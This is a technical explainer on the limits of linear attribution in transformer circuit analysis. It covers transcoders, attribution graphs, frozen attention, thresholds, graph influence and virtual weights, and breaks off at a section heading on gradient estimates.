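# Limits of linear attribution for explaining transformer computation: nonlinearity, attention and reconstruction error in circuit analysis

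## Background: transformers, features and circuits

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's output with a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show which parts influence which. For a language model, the graph runs from the words of a prompt to the predicted next word. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. Linear attribution is one way to assign weights to the edges, so that the weights leading into a node add up to that node's value. Researchers can then use the weights to rank causes, discard the small ones and trace a prediction back to the prompt. But a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, is not a linear function of its input, so every linear attribution method needs some way to handle the nonlinear steps.

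### The residual stream

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector it starts from. Writing $x$ for the vector at one position, and leaving implicit that attention also draws on earlier positions, a layer computes

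$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h}\text{attn}^{h}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. These are scores for each token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier next tokens.

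Linear attribution relies on this additivity. A head or an MLP first multiplies the stream by a matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. The input to a late layer can therefore be split exactly into contributions from each earlier component. Multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which connect the two directly even when many layers lie between them. If a transformer contained only these linear operations, circuit analysis would just require calculating and adding up these contributions.

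### Three nonlinear steps

The bookkeeping breaks in three places: the softmax inside attention, the activation function inside the MLP, and normalization.

Attention is the most intricate of the three, and it helps to pull a head apart into two pieces. For each token position $i$, the head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$, and then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

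$$\text{attn}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(x^{T} W_{QK}\, x\right).$$

The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. This is the OV circuit, and it is linear. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, through the QK circuit. This circuit uses $W_{QK}$ to multiply the vector at the destination with the vector at each candidate source, which gives a score. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that the weights for each destination sum to one. The QK circuit is nonlinear both because the score multiplies the residual stream by itself and because each softmax weight depends on the scores of all the source positions.

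Elhage and colleagues frequently saw a type of error in one-layer models that illustrates the split between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit matches "in" and "at" with the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because neither circuit has access to the whole phrase, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

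Given this split, one can also record every attention pattern $A$ in one run of the model, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so one can read off exact contributions. However, the second run does not show how the patterns arose.

Normalization is mostly a minor complication for linear attribution. Before a layer takes its input from the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only the division is nonlinear, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the other steps can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so holding that number fixed preserves the proportions between contributions. However, the number depends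 on everything in the stream, so a change to any component changes it slightly.

The MLP is harder to analyze than attention. It multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through an activation function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It has no counterpart to the linear OV half of an attention head. Elhage and colleagues saw no way to linearize through the MLP as they had through attention. They studied only models without MLP layers and called this restriction a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the way forward was to understand the neurons one by one, but they had had little success with that.

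### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning each one responds to several unrelated things. An edge between two such neurons may have a definite weight and still explain nothing, because we can't tell what either neuron represents.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated one cause in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features (here, the known entries of a synthetic input) into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then to recover the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Storing more features than a representation has dimensions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference,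 because measuring the stream along one feature's direction also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

The scheme depends on the nonlinearity. In the smallest case, two features share one axis, the first pointing right and the second pointing left, and each is zero most of the time and positive otherwise. A ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero) recovers the first feature when applied to the position on the axis, and the second when applied to the mirror image of that position. The readout goes wrong only when both features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this case, the share of variance the ReLU readout fails to explain falls towards zero as the features grow sparser, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.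 So a network may need its nonlinear steps just to keep its features apart, before it computes anything new with them.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that orthogonal features produce them if the whole set is rotated away from the neuron axes. In both cases, the remedy for circuit analysis is to look for directions instead of neurons. In a trained language model, unlike a toy model, these directions aren't known beforehand, so researchers have to estimate them.

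### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual estimator is a sparse dictionary, a wide network with one hidden layer, trained so that only a few hidden units are active on any input. From here on, "feature" means one of these units. Each feature is active on few inputs and often, but not always, matches a concept a person can name. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the dictionary's output in proportion to that activation.

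Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are dictionaries that share this architecture but differ in their training target. An SAE learns to reconstruct the model activations it receives as input, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to minimize the squared error between the true and predicted MLP output, plus a penalty on total feature activation to keep the activations sparse.

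The change of target determines what a circuit can contain. An SAE describes the contents of the residual stream at one place in terms of features. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a researcher can list the features on both sides, but the connections between them still run through all the MLP's neurons, and each feature is typically a dense mixture of many neurons. The researcher can intervene on an earlier feature and watch a later one, or take a gradient through the MLP, but either result holds only for the input at hand. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives some later feature on one input. A researcher can't tell from this measurement whether English surnames would drive the later feature too, or whether it stays inactive on some other inputs that contain Polish surnames.

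A transcoder stands in for the MLP, so the question can go to its weights. If feature $i$ in one layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $k$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_k$, then the direct contribution of the first to the second at the same token, before the second's own ReLU, is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_k).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, because the dot product is a fixed property of the two features. When the influence passes through an attention head, the product also includes the head's OV matrix and its attention weight, and the attention weight depends on the prompt too. In this sense, an SAE describes what a model represents, while a transcoder models what it computes. But a transcoder is still a second network fitted to the original network's inputs and outputs, with some reconstruction error.

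Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. But interpretability is a modest standard. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely changed from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, and that a feature that is easy to describe in words may play no part in the network's computation.

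The dictionaries of Dunefsky and colleagues are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one for each MLP, and each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as a basis for circuits. A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activations at layer $\ell$ are

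$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums over the features of every layer up to that one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Keeping only the term $\ell' = \ell$ would turn this into a PLT. The training loss adds the prediction error, summed over layers, to a sparsity penalty over all features $i$:

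$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh levels off for large inputs, so a feature that is already strongly active adds little more to the penalty when it grows, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features.

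CLTs give shorter explanations than PLTs because their features can write to more than one layer. Language models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a PLT represents each step with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as PLTs with the same number of features, but the researchers judge CLTs at least as efficient overall because they need fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family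 of open models from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

Dunefsky and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for most of its behaviour on some task. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or single features. Usage varies a good deal, and some authors reserve the word for directions in activation space joined by the network's actual weights.

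Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its output with zero, or with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and measuring how much the model's output changes. Zero is a crude choice because later layers may never receive it in normal operation, and because it removes everything the component supplied, relevant or not.

Activation patching is more selective. Take two prompts that differ in one name:

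- "My neighbour's name is Alice. Good morning,"
- "My neighbour's name is Peter. Good morning,"

Suppose the logit for "Alice" is 4 points above the logit for "Peter" on the Alice prompt and 4 points below it on the Peter prompt. The experimenter runs the Peter prompt and stores the output of one attention head at the final token. The experimenter then runs the Alice prompt, replacing only that output with the stored value and computing the rest of the model as usual. If Alice's lead drops from 4 points to 1, the substitution has shifted the logit difference by 3 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts. This comparison doesn't measure what the head contributes equally to both prompts, such as the information that a greeting calls for a name.

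The model recomputes everything after the patched head, including the nonlinear steps, so the 3 points are the true effect of that substitution. They are not an additive edge weight, because the effects of single patches need not sum to their joint effect. If two heads both carry the name and either is enough, for example, patching one alone may show almost nothing. Patching is also slow because each substitution requires a separate run of the model, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients. Ameisen and colleagues describe patching and related methods as the most common tools for testing hypotheses about circuits, tools that generally do not yield linear weights between units.

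### Two senses of faithfulness

Authors call a circuit "faithful" in two senses, and a circuit can pass in one and fail in the other.

Researchers test a circuit's behavioural faithfulness by ablating the rest of the model and checking whether the model's output prediction stays the same. Dunefsky and colleagues apply a similar test to their dictionaries when they swap a transcoder into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

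Mechanistic faithfulness concerns whether an explanation follows the same intermediate steps as the model. Two programs can both sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one by adding them in sequence and the other by computing 100 × 101 / 2. Their answers agree, but altering a stored value halfway through would reveal the difference. Perturbation experiments on language models apply the same idea. Researchers change a feature's activation and compare the downstream effects in the model with those the explanation predicts. Ameisen and colleagues observe that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would diverge from the model on unfamiliar inputs. Their Copenhagen example raises a milder form of this worry. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT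 graph shows none of this, so if this exchange occurs in the original model, the CLT graph is simpler but less faithful. The problem is greater for a local replacement model, a version of the network rebuilt for one prompt with correction terms that force its activations to match the original's. Agreement on that prompt is then guaranteed, so it is no evidence about mechanism.

### From attention-only models to attribution graphs

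Research on circuits began with vision models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended it to transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main discovery was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Researchers then used patching to find circuits of whole components in larger models. Wang and colleagues described an intricate circuit of attention heads, though on a narrow range of prompts, and Conmy and colleagues automated the search. These methods could identify important heads but did not show what happened inside an MLP. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to include MLPs in feature-level circuits, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and re-examined how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published attribution graphs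 built on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public code library and a web interface, which the developers had already tried on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

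## What an attribution graph computes exactly, and what it assumes

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the transcoder features active at each token, the reconstruction errors, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Each edge weight is the amount that one node directly adds to another. For example, the 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features active on "Digital" have positive edges to features that promote a "D" in the right slot of the acronym, and these have positive edges to a "say DAG" feature and to the logit. The edge weights are exact for a modified network that researchers build separately for each prompt. Showing that they also describe the original model requires separate evidence.

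### Building the local replacement model

To build an attribution graph, the researcher first runs the original model and stores every residual stream vector, MLP output, attention pattern and normalization denominator. The researcher then makes three changes to the network.

First, the researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders. This gives the replacement model, which can run on any prompt but often departs from the original because each transcoder's error changes the inputs to later layers. Next, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their stored values. Elhage and colleagues had already treated attention patterns this way in models without MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the normalization constant by comparing the vector's length before and after normalization.

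The last change is to add error terms. At each layer and token, the researcher subtracts the transcoders' prediction from the stored MLP output and adds the difference back as a constant vector. The MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

$$y^{\ell} = \sum_{s} a_s\, d_s^{\ell} + b^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector that it writes to layer $\ell$, $b^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's output bias and $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ is the error. Because the first layer now produces exactly its original output, the second layer receives exactly its original input, and the same holds all the way up to the logits.

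The construction works with cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses per-layer transcoders to build graphs for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that accepts images, so some of the source nodes are embeddings of image parts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses per-layer transcoders on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

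After the three changes, the only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions of the features themselves.

### Deriving an edge weight

Let $t$ be a feature at some layer and token, with encoder vector $e_t$ and encoder bias $b_t$. Its pre-activation, the value that enters its activation function, is

$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_t + b_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the residual stream at that layer and token. (Normalization now just multiplies by a constant, which $e_t$ can absorb.)

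The edge weights come from expanding $x_t$. It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors, a bias and an error, as above. Each head output is a weighted sum of earlier residual stream vectors, multiplied by the head's OV matrix, and those vectors are again sums of the same kind. Repeating the substitution leaves only embeddings, decoder vectors, errors and biases, and each of these reaches $t$ through matrix multiplications alone. Write $J$ for the matrix that carries a vector from the source's place in the network to the target's. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

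$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to t}\; d_s^{\ell}.$$

The sum covers every layer before the target's layer to which a cross-layer feature writes. A per-layer feature has one term. For an edge from an embedding or error node with vector $v$, the formula reduces to $e_t^{\top} J v$.

$J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another. It is the Jacobian of the original model's residual stream with every derivative through an MLP, an attention pattern or a normalization denominator set to zero. That leaves two ways for a vector to get from one layer to the next. It can stay in the residual stream, in which case its matrix for that step is the identity, or a head $h$ can carry it from token $j$ to token $i$, in which case the matrix is $\alpha^{h}_{ij} W_{OV}^{h}$, with $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$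 the frozen attention weight, times the frozen normalization constant. Multiplying the matrices along one route $p$ gives $\pi_p$, and adding up all the routes gives

$$J = \sum_{p} \pi_p .$$

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, even a vector that stays at one token position has 13 routes through each layer, one through each head and one through the residual connection. That makes 169 routes over two layers and 2,197 over three. An edge's weight is the sum of the contributions from all these routes, so a weight near zero can mean either that every contribution is small or that large ones cancel.

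To compute the edges into $t$ without listing every route, the researcher places $e_t$ at the target's location and runs one backward pass through the frozen network. This gives a vector at every earlier location, and the dot product of that vector with a source's output is the source's edge to $t$. Compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of target nodes. Hanna and Ameisen keep at most 7,500 features per graph and report that attribution takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. When the target is a logit, they use the token's unembedding vector minus the average over the vocabulary, so the edge measures how much a source raises that token's logit relative to the vocabulary average.

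Adding up everything that reaches $t$ recovers its pre-activation:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s \to t} + \beta_t .$$

The term $\beta_t$ collects the feature's own encoder bias and every other constant the network adds along the way. Ameisen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their formulas, while Dunefsky and colleagues count the constant bias vectors as source nodes. (Ameisen and colleagues also print the sum with $w_{s\to t}$ instead of $a_s w_{s\to t}$, apparently by mistake.) Leaving out the biases doesn't affect how the edges rank, but they are needed to explain why a feature with a given set of inputs is active at all.

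### What exactness on one prompt is worth

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations no matter which transcoders it uses. If a transcoder output zero for every input, the error term would equal the entire MLP output, every activation would still match, and the incoming edges and biases would still add up to each target's pre-activation. A better transcoder changes only how much of each sum comes from features rather than error nodes.

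The local replacement model can stop matching the original model when the input changes, because its error terms, attention patterns and normalization denominators stay fixed at their values from the original prompt. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is the square of its input $x$, but the transcoder has learned $2x$. If $x = 3$ on the prompt, the true output is 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3 and the local replacement model computes $2x + 3$. At $x = 4$, the original model gives 16 and the local replacement model gives 11.

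Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope and would have given 15 at $x = 4$. The construction of the local replacement model doesn't guarantee the right slope, so its response can be wrong even for very small changes. Training a transcoder on many inputs brings its slopes closer to the right values, but how close they get has to be measured.

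An edge and a gradient estimate of an intervention both multiply a derivative by an activation or a change in one. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that their way of tracing paths amounts to "input-times-gradient", a standard attribution method. But the derivatives come from different functions. Attribution patching differentiates the original model, including the softmax, the normalization and the MLPs' activation functions, to estimate what would happen if a researcher changed an activation and let everything downstream respond. The estimate is wrong to the extent that those steps are nonlinear between the old value and the new one. An edge has no such error, because the frozen network is linear between two neighbouring nodes. It gives only the source's direct contribution, with the attention patterns, the normalization and all the other features held fixed. Hanna and Ameisen accordingly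 call these direct effects exact "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators".

### A feature that changes where a head attends

A small example shows how far the three quantities can diverge. An attention head at the last token of a prompt attends to two earlier positions with weights 0.9 and 0.1. With full attention, the first position would add $+2$ to some target feature and the second would add $-1$. The target's pre-activation, with no other inputs, is

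$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7 .$$

The weights are unequal because a feature at the first position matches the head's query. This feature raises that position's attention score by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which is the whole gap between the two scores, and adds nothing to what the head copies.

The frozen model splits the 1.7 into $+1.8$ from what the head copies from the first position and $-0.1$ from the second. The matching feature gets an edge of 0 because it has no route to the target through the OV circuit. But removing it from the original model makes the two scores equal, so the attention weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the pre-activation falls to $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The true effect of removal is $-1.2$, about 70 percent of the target's original value.

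A gradient that passes through the softmax gives the feature a nonzero attribution but underestimates its effect. When the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first weight changes by $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ per unit of score. Each unit of weight that moves from the first position to the second lowers the target's pre-activation by 3, so the slope is 0.27, and removing 2.2 units of score should change the pre-activation by about $-0.59$, half the true change. The estimate is too small because the softmax is nearly flat where the head already attends strongly to one position and gets steeper as the weights even out. Here the slope rises from 0.27 to 0.75.

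So the edge of 0 correctly describes what the head copied, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the feature doesn't matter. Something similar may happen in the acronym graph, where the word "National" has very little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Some newer graphs add nodes for attention and trace the QK circuit too, including those generated for Qwen3-1.7B by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

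### Two inputs and one threshold

Edges and effects can disagree for reasons other than frozen attention and poor transcoders. Suppose two source features each add 0.6 to the pre-activation of a target feature whose JumpReLU has a threshold of 1.0. The total of 1.2 exceeds the threshold, so the target's activation is 1.2. Each edge is 0.6, so each source gets half the credit.

If a researcher removes either source, 0.6 remains, so the feature switches off and its activation drops by the full 1.2. Removing both sources also lowers the activation by 1.2, since it can't fall below zero. The two single-ablation effects add up to 2.4, so they double-count the drop. The edges do add up to 1.2, but they don't show that the feature needs both sources. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.3, the edges match the effects of removal even less well, because one edge is three times the other although removing either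 source still switches the feature off.

In this example, the local replacement model behaves the same way as the original because it keeps the features' thresholds. The mismatch arises when that model is converted to the graph, whose edges record sums but not thresholds.

Features of this type occur in language models. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found what they call lookup-table features, one of which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They also show why the model needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. Then its pre-activations on $1+4$ and $2+3$ have the same total as those on $1+3$ and $2+4$, so if it is active on both of the first pair, it must be active on at least one of the second. No feature computed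 this way can therefore respond to every way of making 5 and to nothing else. The lookup-table features detect particular combinations first, and later features gather the combinations that give the same sum. In the graph, a lookup-table feature has a positive edge from each of the two digits, but these edges would look the same if either digit alone were enough to activate it.

### From edges to paths

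Most influence in a graph is indirect, and a direct edge can miss it completely. In the acronym graph, for example, the "Analytics" features affect the logit mainly through features like "say DA_" that come later in the network. To measure such chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each target so that they sum to one:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{r} |E_{r \to t}|} .$$

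The strength of a path is the product of its entries in $A$. Squaring $A$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it does the same for three steps, and so on. Graph influence is the total over all lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep. $B$ can be pictured as a random walk that starts at a node $t$, such as a logit, and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with probability equal to its entry in $A$. The walk stops when it reaches an embedding or an error node, since neither has inputs. $B_{ts}$ is the probability that the walk passes through $s$.

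This number has a clear meaning when every edge is positive and there are no biases. In that case, $A_{ts}$ is $a_s w_{s\to t} / a_t$, the share of $t$'s activation that comes directly from $s$. The intermediate activations cancel along a path, so $B_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s activation that comes through $s$ by any route. This interpretation fails for real graphs, which have many negative edges.

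Consider a logit with three inputs: $+2$ from feature $P$, $-2$ from feature $Q$ and $+1$ from feature $R$. A fourth feature, $S$, is the only input to both $P$ and $Q$. After rescaling the absolute values, $P$ and $Q$ have shares of 0.4 each and $R$ has 0.2, so the graph influence of $S$ is 0.8, four times that of $R$. But removing $S$ switches off both $P$ and $Q$ and leaves the logit unchanged, while removing $R$ lowers it from 1 to 0. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This lowers the influence of $S$ to two thirds and raises that of $R$ to one third, but it still ranks $S$ above $R$ and also deletes $Q$ from the explanation.

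Keeping the signs and multiplying the raw weights $w$ along each path would solve this particular problem. The result would be the derivative of the logit in the local replacement model, with the set of active features held fixed, and $S$ would correctly get a total of zero. But a zero would hide the fact that $S$ drives two strong, opposed mechanisms, which a researcher deciding which nodes to show might want to know. Absolute values are useful for finding parts of a graph with strong connections, but they are a poor guide to the direction of a node's effect or whether it has any net effect.

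Neither version accounts for thresholds. If a feature with a threshold of 1.0 has a pre-activation of 1.02, and one source supplies 0.05 of that, the source's share is about 5 percent. But removing the source would turn off the feature and everything that depends on it.

A feature can also have a large influence on a token's logit but little influence on whether the model chooses that token. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should output "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They found features for the planned word and measured what proportion of the graph's total influence passed through them. This proportion was higher when the model correctly output "an", but never large. They think much of the rest passes through features that promote articles in general, which raise the logits for "a" and "an" alike and so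 have little effect on the choice between them.

Graph influence determines which parts of the graph a reader sees. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that make up about 80 percent of the influence on the logits, then the edges that make up about 98 percent of what remains. This removes roughly nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. It also tends to remove anything that the influence measure underrates, such as a feature that acts only by changing attention patterns. The earlier procedure of Dunefsky and colleagues works back from a chosen feature and keeps the $N$ largest contributions at each step. It ranks them by signed value, so it discards the most strongly inhibitory inputs first.

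### Features that are silent on the prompt

An inactive feature has $a_s = 0$, so all of its outgoing edges are zero, and attribution graphs leave such features out. This keeps the graphs manageable. In the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an average of 235 features out of 30 million are active at each token. Omitting the inactive features also assumes that only active features contribute to the output.

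An attribution graph shows only active features, so it can omit suppression that helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general form of a question adds 1.5 to a "can't answer" feature's pre-activation and that recognizing Michael Jordan's name adds $-2$. The pre-activation is then $-0.5$, so the feature is off and the graph shows neither the feature nor the suppression. Without the "known person" features, the pre-activation would be 1.5, and the "can't answer" feature would switch on and push the model towards declining. The suppression is therefore part of why the model answers. If the model invents an answer about someone it knows nothing about, the most important thing to explain may be why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

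An inactive feature's pre-activation of $-0.5$ can be split into incoming edges just as well as an active feature's 1.7, so a researcher who already suspects an inactive feature can add it to the graph as a target. Finding the right one among millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts in pairs, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and looked at the features active on at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. The paired prompts worked, but they require the researcher to guess beforehand which contrast matters, and much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they don't need a starting hypothesis.

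### Weights that hold for every prompt

One might hope to avoid the limits of a single prompt by ignoring activations and reading the connections straight from the weights. Part of each edge allows this. Among the routes that make up $J$, one stays in the residual stream the whole way, and its contribution to the weight (apart from the normalization constant) is

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell} .$$

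This is the virtual weight between two features, the cross-layer version of the fixed dot product between a decoder vector and an encoder vector. Routes through attention heads have no fixed value.

Virtual weights can reveal what a feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how much each token would directly add to the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell from this list, without any example text, that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

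Virtual weights between features are much harder to interpret. Because of superposition, almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them has no effect on the model's behavior, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes names of games, some of the strongest virtual weights made sense, such as one from a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many came from features with no apparent connection to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. Some of these features may fire together on text outside the sample, so the result is only suggestive.

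Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. Tying a graph to one prompt helps with this, because an edge includes the source's activation and only active features become targets, so a weight between features that never fire together cannot appear.

To recover general connections, Ameisen and colleagues rescale each virtual weight by how the two features behave on real text. Their preferred version is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA),

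$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\langle a_s\, a_t \rangle}{\langle a_t \rangle}\, V_{st},$$

where the angle brackets are averages over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. For the games feature, reordering the connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated ones and kept the ones that made sense.

However, the correction can matter more than the weight it corrects. A virtual weight of 5 between features that never fire together correctly becomes 0, but a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source's average activation in the formula is 20. A very weak connection can therefore rank near the top, and Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values. The result also depends on the text used to compute the averages, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) counts as a limit on TWERA's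 reliability as a fully weight-based method. TWERA also fails on inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two never fire together, so their connection gets a value of zero. TWERA would miss the link from known people to "can't answer" features for this reason.

A simpler remedy is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most of the virtual weights among features selected this way were easy to interpret. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The method requires a domain small enough to enumerate, and arithmetic is unusual in allowing this.

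In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) question whether geometry is the right place to look for interference. They define a measure that combines the overlap between features with how the features are used. It can separate weak, frequent interactions from strong, rare ones, and helpful overlap from harmful overlap. Scoring connections one by one can also miss the nonlinear interactions that occur when a researcher changes several weights together, a problem that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses. In tests on a toy model from Olah and colleagues with a 128-by-128 matrix of virtual weights, the experimenters kept only the highest-scoring weights, set all the others to zero at once and measured the model's loss for different numbers of retained weights. With the best scoring method, some of the reduced models had a lower loss than the complete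 one.

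## Gradient estimates compared with exact interventions

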